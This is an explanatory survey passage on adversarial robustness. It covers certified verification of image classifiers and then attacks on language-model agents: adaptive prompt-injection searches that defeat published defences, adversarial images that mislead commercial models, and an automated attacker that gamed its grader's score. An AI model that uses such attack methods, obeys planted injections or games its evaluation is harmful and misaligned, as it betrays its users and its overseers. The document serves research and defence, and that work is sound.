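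A full curve can also make comparing two networks quicker. Giving the attack more computation can only lower a network's curve, so if a quick test already puts a new network's curve below the thoroughly tested curve of an existing one, the developer can reject the new network without further testing.

### Changes the network never trained on

Most networks in RobustBench's main tables are tested on the same kind of change they were trained on, and they often do much worse on other kinds. The next table shows the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks from *Adversarial Frontiers* under three distances. $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.

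| Trained against | $L_1$, budget 12 | $L_2$, budget 0.5 | $L_\infty$, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ changes | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| $L_2$ changes | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| $L_1$ changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| $L_0$ changes (a few pixels) | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

Under $L_\infty$, the network in the first row ranks first by area, but it keeps only 7.8% under $L_1$. A network trained for the $L_1$ budget keeps 51.7%, so that budget isn't impossibly large.

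Some kinds of training do help against attacks that the network was not trained on. None of the networks in the middle three rows trained against $L_0$ attacks. When the 20 networks are ranked by area under $L_0$, a network trained for $L_0$ came first, the one trained on the other three distances came second, and the one trained on $L_1$ came third. The broader training left the second of these weaker under $L_\infty$, where it came 15th. Training against several kinds of change therefore seems a better preparation for an unknown attack than training against $L_\infty$ alone, but the evidence comes from a handful of networks, and all four distances still measure changes to individual pixel values.

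Weather is a less artificial test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest level of simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly. Three networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly, and the one that did best in fog had the lowest robust accuracy of the three on the leaderboard. Fog is an unusually bad case, and they report that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the set. The fog was also not an attack on any particular network. Still, a developer of a driving system who picked a network by its $L_\infty$ score could end up with one that is much less accurate in fog than an ordinary network.

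Scores also depend heavily on the dataset. The best robust accuracy is 73.7% on CIFAR-10 but 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On ImageNet, whose photographs are closer to what a deployed system would see, the best of the ten networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* had a robust accuracy of about 54%, with half the $L_\infty$ budget. A developer can use RobustBench to find out which training methods have held up against a competent attack, but still has to measure how well they work on the images and the kinds of change that the system will meet.

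## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

For some networks and some budgets, it can. A certificate for an input $x$ is a proof that

$$C(x+\delta) = C(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

If the proof is correct, no later attack within the budget can disprove it. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

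The formula compares the network's answers near $x$ with its answer at $x$, so it can hold even if all of them are wrong. It also covers only one input. After deployment, a camera will produce images that nobody has certified, and certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how many of them would be classified correctly and could be certified as robust.

### One small network, three methods

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to certify by hand. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the correct class's lead over the only other class:

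$$m(a,b) = \max(a+b,\,0) - \max(a-b,\,0) - 0.5$$

At (0.5, 0.5) the lead is 0.5. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the lead stays positive under any $L_\infty$ change to the input of up to 0.15.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each stage. Both inputs lie between 0.35 and 0.65, so $a+b$ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, and $a-b$ between −0.3 and 0.3. The ReLUs leave the first range unchanged and cut the second to between 0 and 0.3. The lead is therefore at least $0.7 - 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which doesn't rule out an error.

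There is no error, because $a+b$ can equal 0.7 only when both inputs are 0.35, and then $a-b$ is 0 instead of 0.3. Interval arithmetic treats the hidden units as if they could vary independently, so in a deep network its bounds get looser with each layer.

Linear bounds keep part of the connection between the units. For $a-b$ between −0.3 and 0.3, the second ReLU's output is never above the straight line $0.5(a-b) + 0.15$. Substituting this line gives

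$$m \ge (a+b) - 0.5(a-b) - 0.15 - 0.5 = 0.5a + 1.5b - 0.65 .$$

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.35, where it equals 0.05. That is positive, so the developer has a certificate.

An exact method handles the two cases of the second ReLU separately. If $a \le b$, its output is zero and the lead is $a + b - 0.5$. If $a \ge b$, the lead is $2b - 0.5$. Each formula is linear and has a minimum of 0.2 within the budget.

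| Method | Lowest lead it allows at a budget of 0.15 | Certifies budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.10 | 0.125 |
| Linear bounds | 0.05 | 0.167 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.20 | 0.25 |

At a budget of 0.3, the exact method finds the adversarial example (0.2, 0.2), where the lead is −0.1. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds fail to prove robustness, but they don't show that an adversarial example exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a safe input.

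### Solving for an adversarial example

For a larger network, an exact verifier can write the whole problem as a set of constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. Its output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le u s, \quad h \le z - l(1-s),$$

where $s$ is either 0 or 1. Setting $s = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $s = 0$ forces $h = 0$. The solver looks for an input within the budget that meets these constraints at every ReLU and gives the wrong answer. If it can show that there is none, that is the certificate.

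A ReLU whose input can't change sign needs no $s$, but each of the others may double the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce about $10^{30}$ cases. The best current verifiers combine both approaches in a method called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds first. If the bounds are too loose, they split one ReLU into its two cases and compute new bounds for each. This leaves fewer cases to check because a single bound can often settle a huge group of them at once.

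### What current verifiers can settle

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points by proving the property or finding a counterexample, and a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. In 2025, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets were public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

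*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
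|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within about two minutes each. These networks have only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The properties cover ranges of situations instead of small regions around test examples, so a proof applies even to situations that nobody thought to test. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because they are specific situations in which a network breaks a stated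 rule.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network but left more than a third of those on the tiny transformers unsolved. The number of inputs that may change also matters, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any property of them.

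The benchmark designers chose the problems, so the share of proofs in the table isn't certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, for example, they removed images that a basic linear-bound method could already certify.

### Certified accuracy is much lower than robust accuracy

Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds. In interval-based training, for example, they compute the bounds during training and adjust the weights to lower the worst loss the bounds allow. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks trained in a related way, which its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, describes as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

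The table gives his results for the $L_\infty$ distance. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy. This sum is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, assuming the verifier was right about all the other images.

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
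| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 35.5%, while the leading network on RobustBench is 73.7% accurate under attack. The certified network's accuracy on unaltered images is only 57.2%, lower than the leader's under attack. A faster verifier would hardly help, since timeouts account for only 1.3 points. Most of the gap comes from the network itself, which is smaller than the leader and trained so that its robustness can be proved.

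At 2/255, however, the wide network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy, because the verifier timed out on so many images. A developer who ranked the networks by certified accuracy would partly be ranking them by how easy they are to verify.

The certified network's 35.5% is a guaranteed minimum on the test images, while the leader's 73.7% is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. If attackers are limited to changes of 8/255, the leader would have to lose more than half of its measured robustness before the certified network became the better choice. That seems unlikely, given how well adversarial training has stood up to attack.

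### Randomised smoothing

Another approach is to change the classifier so that a simple proof applies to it. Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds normally distributed noise $\eta$ to the image and returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

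Suppose that $f$ gives label $A$ to the noisy image with probability at least $\underline{p_A}$, and gives every other label with probability at most $\overline{p_B}$, where $\underline{p_A} \ge \overline{p_B}$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then returns $A$ for every change with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\Big).$$

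The inverse normal function, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$. The other labels can't have a combined probability above $1 - \underline{p_A}$. Using this for $\overline{p_B}$ simplifies the radius to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p_A} = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or about 1.16.

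The proof considers the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If all we know is that 99% of the original cloud has label $A$, the worst case is a straight boundary perpendicular to the move, 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. A change of 1.0 moves the cloud by two standard deviations, leaving 63% of the copies with label $A$. A change of 1.16 moves the centre onto the boundary, and the vote is tied. Every other possible classifier leaves $A$ with at least as many votes, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design.

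Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius. A smoothed network may resist larger changes, but proving that would take more information about the network.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the certificate depends on random samples. The standard procedure picks a label using 100 noisy copies of the image, then uses another 100,000 to find a lower bound on that label's probability. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure gives no certificate. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 images could produce about ten false ones.

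Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that label's true probability $p$ may be slightly below 1. The chance that every copy gets the label is $p^{100{,}000}$. Setting this equal to the allowed error rate of 0.001 gives $p \approx 0.99993$, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations of a normal distribution. The radius therefore can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label. Raising the limit to $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 agreeing copies, and raising it to $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million.

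More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The table shows the best ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019.

| $L_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These were the first strong certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs, but the radii are small by the standards of the $L_\infty$ benchmarks. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one brightness level. The 49% therefore can't be compared with robust accuracy at RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255.

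Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Classifying one with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies it declined for 1%. An attacker can also make the system decline often by pushing the vote close to a tie without leaving the certified radius. This could be as harmful as an error if the system has to act immediately.

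### Rounding errors

Many proofs treat a network as a formula over exact numbers, but computers round the result of every operation. If a verifier proves that the correct class scores 0.0000001 higher than the next class, rounding could reverse their order on a real machine.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit floating-point error in neural network verification. They searched for inputs that disproved an exact verifier's robustness claims about an existing network. They also built networks whose design and weights made a conservative verifier give wrong results. The search started from artificial inputs, so it left open whether ordinary test images were affected. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) showed that they were by finding adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered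 test images.

The standard repair is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact answer. But the deployed network also rounds its calculations, so its output can differ from the exact answer. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same weights. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers are unsound for networks as people deploy them. Similarly, the proof may not carry over if a developer verifies a network and then stores its weights at lower precision to make it faster.

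A complete fix would have to model the arithmetic of the deployed system, or cover every order of operations and precision it might use. A less demanding option is to accept a certificate only if the proven lead is larger than a safe estimate of the total rounding error. This should work reasonably well for a network the developer trained, but it is riskier for one from an untrusted supplier, who can choose weights that make rounding errors large.

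VNN-COMP has faced the same problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the allowed inputs, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a very close case can still depend on that software.

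### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have ordinary bugs. In the main track in 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's results may all be correct, but the designers had already removed most images for which a strong PGD attack could find an adversarial example, and they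 warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. It still got full marks on two benchmarks, with a total of 79 such verdicts, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a tool has proved anything.

Some benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One includes hidden counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding, like the planted adversarial examples used to test an attack. A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal. Checking proofs matters more as verifiers become easier to write. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in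 two months with an AI coding assistant. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, but an independent check of its proofs would be better evidence that it is reliable.

### Certificates for adversarial inputs

A valid certificate can still mislead someone who uses it to decide whether to trust an answer. In the small network above, an attacker who moves the input from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.1) reduces the lead to −0.3, so the network gives the wrong answer. An exact verifier would certify this wrong answer against any further change smaller than 0.15.

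*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows that an image can get both a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. Its Shadow Attack searches for such images by making changes that are large in total but hard to notice. Anyone who took a large radius as a sign that the label was correct would trust these mislabeled images.

The paper acknowledges that this doesn't invalidate the certificates. The altered image lies outside the region certified around the original, and certified accuracy on a labelled test set is unaffected because it counts only correct answers. Displaying the radius as a measure of confidence after deployment, when nobody knows the right label, is a mistake.

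Certificates can help an attacker. If the original image has a certified radius of 1.0, the attacker can skip everything within that distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this kind of information to guide an attack, and reports that the attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and that the median change was over 10% smaller. Hiding the radius would make this harder for an outsider, but a white-box attacker can compute it. Certifying a network is still useful because the certified region remains free of adversarial examples.

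### Proofs about the wrong changes

A proof of robustness covers only changes within its budget. As Zhang and colleagues point out, attackers can often succeed with stickers or unusual inputs instead of subtle changes. A stop-sign classifier's certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a sticker that turns part of the sign from red to white.

Verifiers can work with other kinds of change if someone can describe them mathematically. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network shears handwritten digits, slanting them to one side, before they reach the classifier. The verifier checks every shear within a set range instead of every small change to the pixels. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to eight. These results apply to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the shearing network imitates it accurately, which the verifier doesn't check.

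In another benchmark, tools try to certify that a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves or turns. This is much closer to what a robot would experience, and three tools settled 99 of the 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, so a real robot would leave the certified range almost as soon as it moved.

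## Do the same problems arise in testing language models?

Most of the same problems arise, and several get worse. A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and writes a reply. If a developer connects it to tools such as email or a bank account, it becomes an agent, which can also take actions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content its developer tried to prevent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for.

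Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that the problem of adversarial attacks is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. A decade of work hasn't solved it for images, even though that research had a clear goal, a fixed limit on how much an attacker could change an image, and a simple score.

### No perturbation budget

An image attack needs a budget, meaning a limit on how much it can change the picture, because a large enough change can alter the right answer. If someone swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". But a rule that a language model must not give instructions for explosives applies to every input, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to an original. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be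 pointless with a classifier because anyone can train a classifier to give wrong answers.

Without an attack budget, robustness figures are hard to compare, because two studies can both report a 20% attack success rate after allowing very different attacks. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text the user has just typed breaks a rule, but its output gives the user no new information.

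Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to check whether a language model will never supply certain knowledge, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. They are replying to some researchers who think that language models are the easier case because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They also consider the view that the field has simply moved from a toy problem to the real one. That view seems fair, but a toy problem lets researchers measure progress, so Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work go back to narrow, well-defined problems.

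### Searching through words

An attacker can change a pixel by 1/255 and see whether the loss rises, but text doesn't allow such small steps because a token can only be replaced with another token. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token, and the nearest other token may be too far away for that prediction to be accurate. FGSM has the same weakness when its single step is large.

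The search space is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that a well-known gradient-guided attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) for a single string of 20 tokens. They still consider such attacks unreliable.

Automated attacks were far better than people at finding errors in image classifiers, but skilled people often do better than automated attacks on language models. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than it was for an image classifier.

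### Imperfect graders

Deciding whether a language model's reply is harmful takes more judgement than checking whether a classifier's label is right. Researchers usually use another language model to grade the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the grader, it can get a nearly perfect score, because the filter and the grader miss the same harmful replies. People without expertise also struggle to grade replies, for example when judging whether a set of instructions would work.

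Repeated attempts make grading errors much more serious. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful. With one attempt per request, this raises the measured success rate by at most about two points. With 100 attempts per request and independent errors, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%, of requests.

Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score without achieving its goal, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Tests of prompt injection partly avoid this problem, because a program can often check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or making a payment.

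A tester also has to measure whether the model is still useful, since a model can be safe just by refusing every request. Companies often update their models without saying so, so nobody can then repeat the test on the same system.

### Twelve defences re-tested

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve published defences from four families:

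- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the model's input, for example to separate the user's request from other text (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO).
- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of known attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Filters use a second model to screen what goes in or comes out (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
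- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about (Data Sentinel and MELON).

Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose automated attack not adapted to the defence. For each defence, the new study used whichever of these methods seemed most likely to work: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search run by language models, and human attackers.

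It tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings while an attacker tries to make it do something else. In the automated search, one language model wrote candidate injections and another scored the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows, for two models, the share of 80 scenarios in which the attack succeeded. "Static" is AgentDojo's own fixed attack, and the second column shows how many ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed without an attack.

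| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
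| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A static test can make a useless defence look effective. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer could have added a useless one and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%.

The remaining defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

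The results for MELON also give a rough estimate of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. On a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time when it did.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made these agents no more robust. Their results roughly support this for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger search would succeed against GPT-5 Mini too, and they say that results vary a lot between runs. Both points are plausible, but the table alone doesn't show that Spotlighting failed to help GPT-5 Mini.

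### People against the program

The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search attacked the same combination of model, defence and task in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because hundreds could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search outperformed the other two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that a skilled person outperforms the program.

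On five of six models in the competition, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard switched on than with it off (23.8% against 9.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example). The filter probably did not help the attackers. The share of successful submissions depends heavily on who enters, how hard they try and how often they resubmit, so it is a poor measure of a defence, and whether anyone succeeded at all is more informative.

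The study tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could break the defences, so it didn't measure how much protection they give against someone with less. It also left out agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection cannot change such a plan.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did test defences of this kind, using a benchmark that writes new injections for each defended agent instead of reusing a fixed list. Its attacker is much weaker than the one in the twelve-defence study, because it doesn't know which defence is running, learns only how often an injection succeeded, and gets only six rounds of rewriting. Each injection also has to work across the different user requests that might lead the agent to read it.

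The benchmark covered ten defences and five models. The table gives the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack. The last four rows show what Ma and colleagues call system-level defences.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
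| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

System-level defences limit what an injection can make an agent do, without having to recognise the text as malicious. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to actions that fit the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted content from deciding a consequential action, such as whom to pay. Rewording an injection doesn't change where it came from, which explains why CaMeL and ROPE held up well. DRIFT also relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against it.

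Defences can reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 67% without a defence. Blocking attacks is not enough by itself, since an agent that did nothing would also block them all. The reduction also depends on the tasks. Progent shows little reduction in the table, but on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, it cut the completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, and AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. However, some of the same people developed both AutoDojo and ROPE, so this result needs an independent check.

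In several rows, AutoDojo does worse than the static attack. This is partly because Ma and colleagues required it to report a newly written injection, even if one of the old ones it started from worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate. All the figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

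A more serious limitation is that the attacker knows nothing about the defence. Someone who knew exactly which actions Progent allowed could look for a harmful one among them. The twelve-defence study didn't include these four defences, so neither study shows how well they would resist a well-informed attacker. Results against PIGuard suggest that the attacker's knowledge could matter a lot. AutoDojo succeeded only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the larger search, which could see the filter's confidence score, succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different models and tasks, but a developer could have called either one "adaptive".

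For the same reason, a low attack success rate against an undefended model may give false assurance. AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, a lower rate than against GPT-4o-mini with any defence except CaMeL. The choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice of filter. But GPT-5 Mini also looked safe until a harder search found attacks that worked against it.

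Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the user left more decisions to the agent. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified the whole task, and in 54% of cases where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. The 54% is a rough figure, because there were only 24 such cases per defence. When a user delegates in this way, a harmful instruction can look the same as a legitimate one, which leaves a filter little to detect. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests could therefore make a filter look more effective than it would be with users who delegate freely.

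### Altered images shown to deployed models

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, so the original kind of adversarial example, with a perturbation budget and a correct answer, applies to them too. Zhang and colleagues used transfer attacks to fool commercial models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, usually with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked each model five times whether the picture was authentic. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the event fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% of answers, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. For seven of the eight photographs, every model was wrong at least once in five attempts, so a low average error rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep asking.

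In another test, researchers showed four models 90 altered portraits of public figures. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. The researchers left out the Claude and GPT models, which decline to identify people in pictures. Refusing prevents this error, but the model may still misread the picture.

Safety filters have the same weakness. Three image generators refused to edit any of ten sexually explicit pictures, but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of alteration.

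In these tests, the model follows its rules but applies them to a picture it has misread. Training it to refuse harmful requests therefore doesn't help, and a developer who has tested only for jailbreaks and prompt injections won't have tested for this failure. When the researchers altered a picture of the packaging of a drug known to cause birth defects, five models each said, in all five attempts, that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave the correct warning.

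That attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, because the models could read the name on the box. Prominent text also made other attacks harder. Long answers sometimes revealed the error by naming what the model had mistaken the image for, and an attentive viewer could notice some of the alterations.

Zhang and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds, since a real attacker could try many versions in private and publish only one that works. That is reasonable for an attacker who can choose the picture. But the researchers chose their pictures by hand, so the rates don't show how often the attack would work on a picture someone else picked.

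## Can AI agents do the attacking?

AI agents can do some of the attacking. In 2025, the strongest published combination of agents broke 37% of a set of real defences. Newer models can probably do better, but no comparable figure seems to exist for them.

Automation matters because few people know how to design an adaptive attack, and each new defence needs its own. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack runs without an expert but doesn't adjust to the defence. Breaking a single defence also doesn't usually count as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that later work has shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective. Its search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. Even if many of those were false matches, independent researchers have probably never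 attacked most defences.

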